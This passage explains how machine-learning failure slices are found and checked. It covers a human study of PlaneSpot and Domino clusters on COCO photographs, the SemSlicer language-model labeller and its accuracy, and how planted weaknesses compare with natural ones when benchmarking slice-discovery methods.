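A cluster doesn't come with a reliable description, so a person usually has to work out what its items have in common. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, 15 computer science students did this with groups of COCO photographs produced by PlaneSpot and Domino, and with random samples of the model's errors. None of the errors were planted. The researchers could find at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 resulting hypotheses about where the model does badly. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on images of the object in general.

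| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore seems to help, but about a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were still wrong. The two algorithms also ranked in the opposite order on planted slices in COCO photographs, though this is weak evidence because the gap between them here could be due to chance.

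Random errors did fairly well because they overrepresent the kinds of images the model tends to get wrong. A kind of image with three times the usual error rate is three times as common among the errors as among all images, so a careful person can sometimes notice it.

Even when at least 15 of the 20 images in a group fitted the participant's description, only 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. This is a problem for evaluations that treat *coherence*, the extent to which a slice's images have something in common, as a sign of quality, such as the measure Yu and colleagues propose for data without known slices. Three people described each group, but all three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups.

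### Labelling every item that fits

Researchers can check a cluster made of failures by writing down a description of it, finding every item that fits, and measuring accuracy on all of them, including the ones the model got right. A keyword search is often too crude to find them all. In one set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which uses a language model to label which texts belong to a slice. A user enters a description such as "Muslim". The program turns it into a yes/no question, has GPT-4 answer it for a few example texts, and gives the question and answered examples to a smaller model that labels the whole dataset. Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice this way cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

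The researchers compared its labels with existing ones for 26 slices. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly included items, was 72% without human help and 76% when a person edited the question. Scores varied widely, and the next table shows how this affected the measured accuracy of the models under test.

| Slice | F1 of the labels | Accuracy, existing labels | Accuracy, SemSlicer's labels | Accuracy on whole dataset |
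|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trans", hate-speech test | 95% | 53.3% | 52.7% | 69.4% |
| "gay", hate-speech test | 70% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| "homosexual", online comments | 41% | 82.8% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| "male", online comments | 30% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 93.5% |

In the two slices of online comments, labelling errors made the weakness look smaller. In the "gay" slice, they created a weakness that doesn't appear under the existing labels. This was the only false alarm, and SemSlicer detected all seven slices that were significantly weak under the existing labels. But both sets of labels cover the same items and the same model errors, so a slice that looks weak by chance under one set will often look weak under the other. The comparison tests the labelling, so a developer still needs fresh data to confirm the weakness.

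Some of the apparent labelling errors may be mistakes by the human annotators. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had included and the annotators had not, and judged that 24 belonged. One pattern the annotators missed was the use of "scripture" in comments related to Christianity. SemSlicer used models that are now old, and current ones would probably label more accurately.

A better labeller can't fix a vague description, though. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher realised they needed texts about an imbalance of power between people, and SemSlicer had to relabel the data with that description.

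### Planted and natural weaknesses

Planted slices are usually much more severe than natural ones. Accuracy is nearly 99 points lower inside a SpotCheck slice than outside it, while the gap for "though" is 12 points. In the simulated audits of Repantis and colleagues, JANUS confirmed gaps of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. A method that finds 88% of SpotCheck's slices could therefore miss most weaknesses of ordinary size.

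Planted slices also tend to be defined by properties that someone has already labelled. Yu and colleagues object that such labels may not cover the ways a model actually fails. Some natural weaknesses may have no short description, and a benchmark made from labels can't include them.

When Plumb and colleagues tried to plant weaknesses in 90 models by mislabelling groups of COCO photographs, 25 of the models didn't learn all the weaknesses they were meant to. Models were less likely to learn narrow weaknesses, such as "elephants with people", when there were several to learn. The researchers left those 25 models out, so a larger share of the weaknesses in the test were broad ones, which are easier to find. They consider it an open question whether weaknesses that come from mislabelled training data differ from natural ones.

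A developer can get a more relevant answer by planting weaknesses of a realistic size in their own results file. For example, they could shuffle the errors among 20,000 tweets to remove any real pattern, pick a word that occurs in about 340 of them, and mark 14% of the right answers on those tweets as wrong. This raises the error rate for the word from 14% to about 26%, as with "though". If they repeat this with 100 words and the search lists the planted word in its top ten results for 70 of them, it finds about 70% of weaknesses of that size and frequency. Running the search on the shuffled errors without a planted word shows how many false slices it reports.

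This works for any search that needs only the items and their scores, but not for PlaneSpot or the method of Wang and colleagues, which also use the model's internal representation. The model didn't actually fail on the tweets marked as wrong, so its representation would not reflect the planted weakness.
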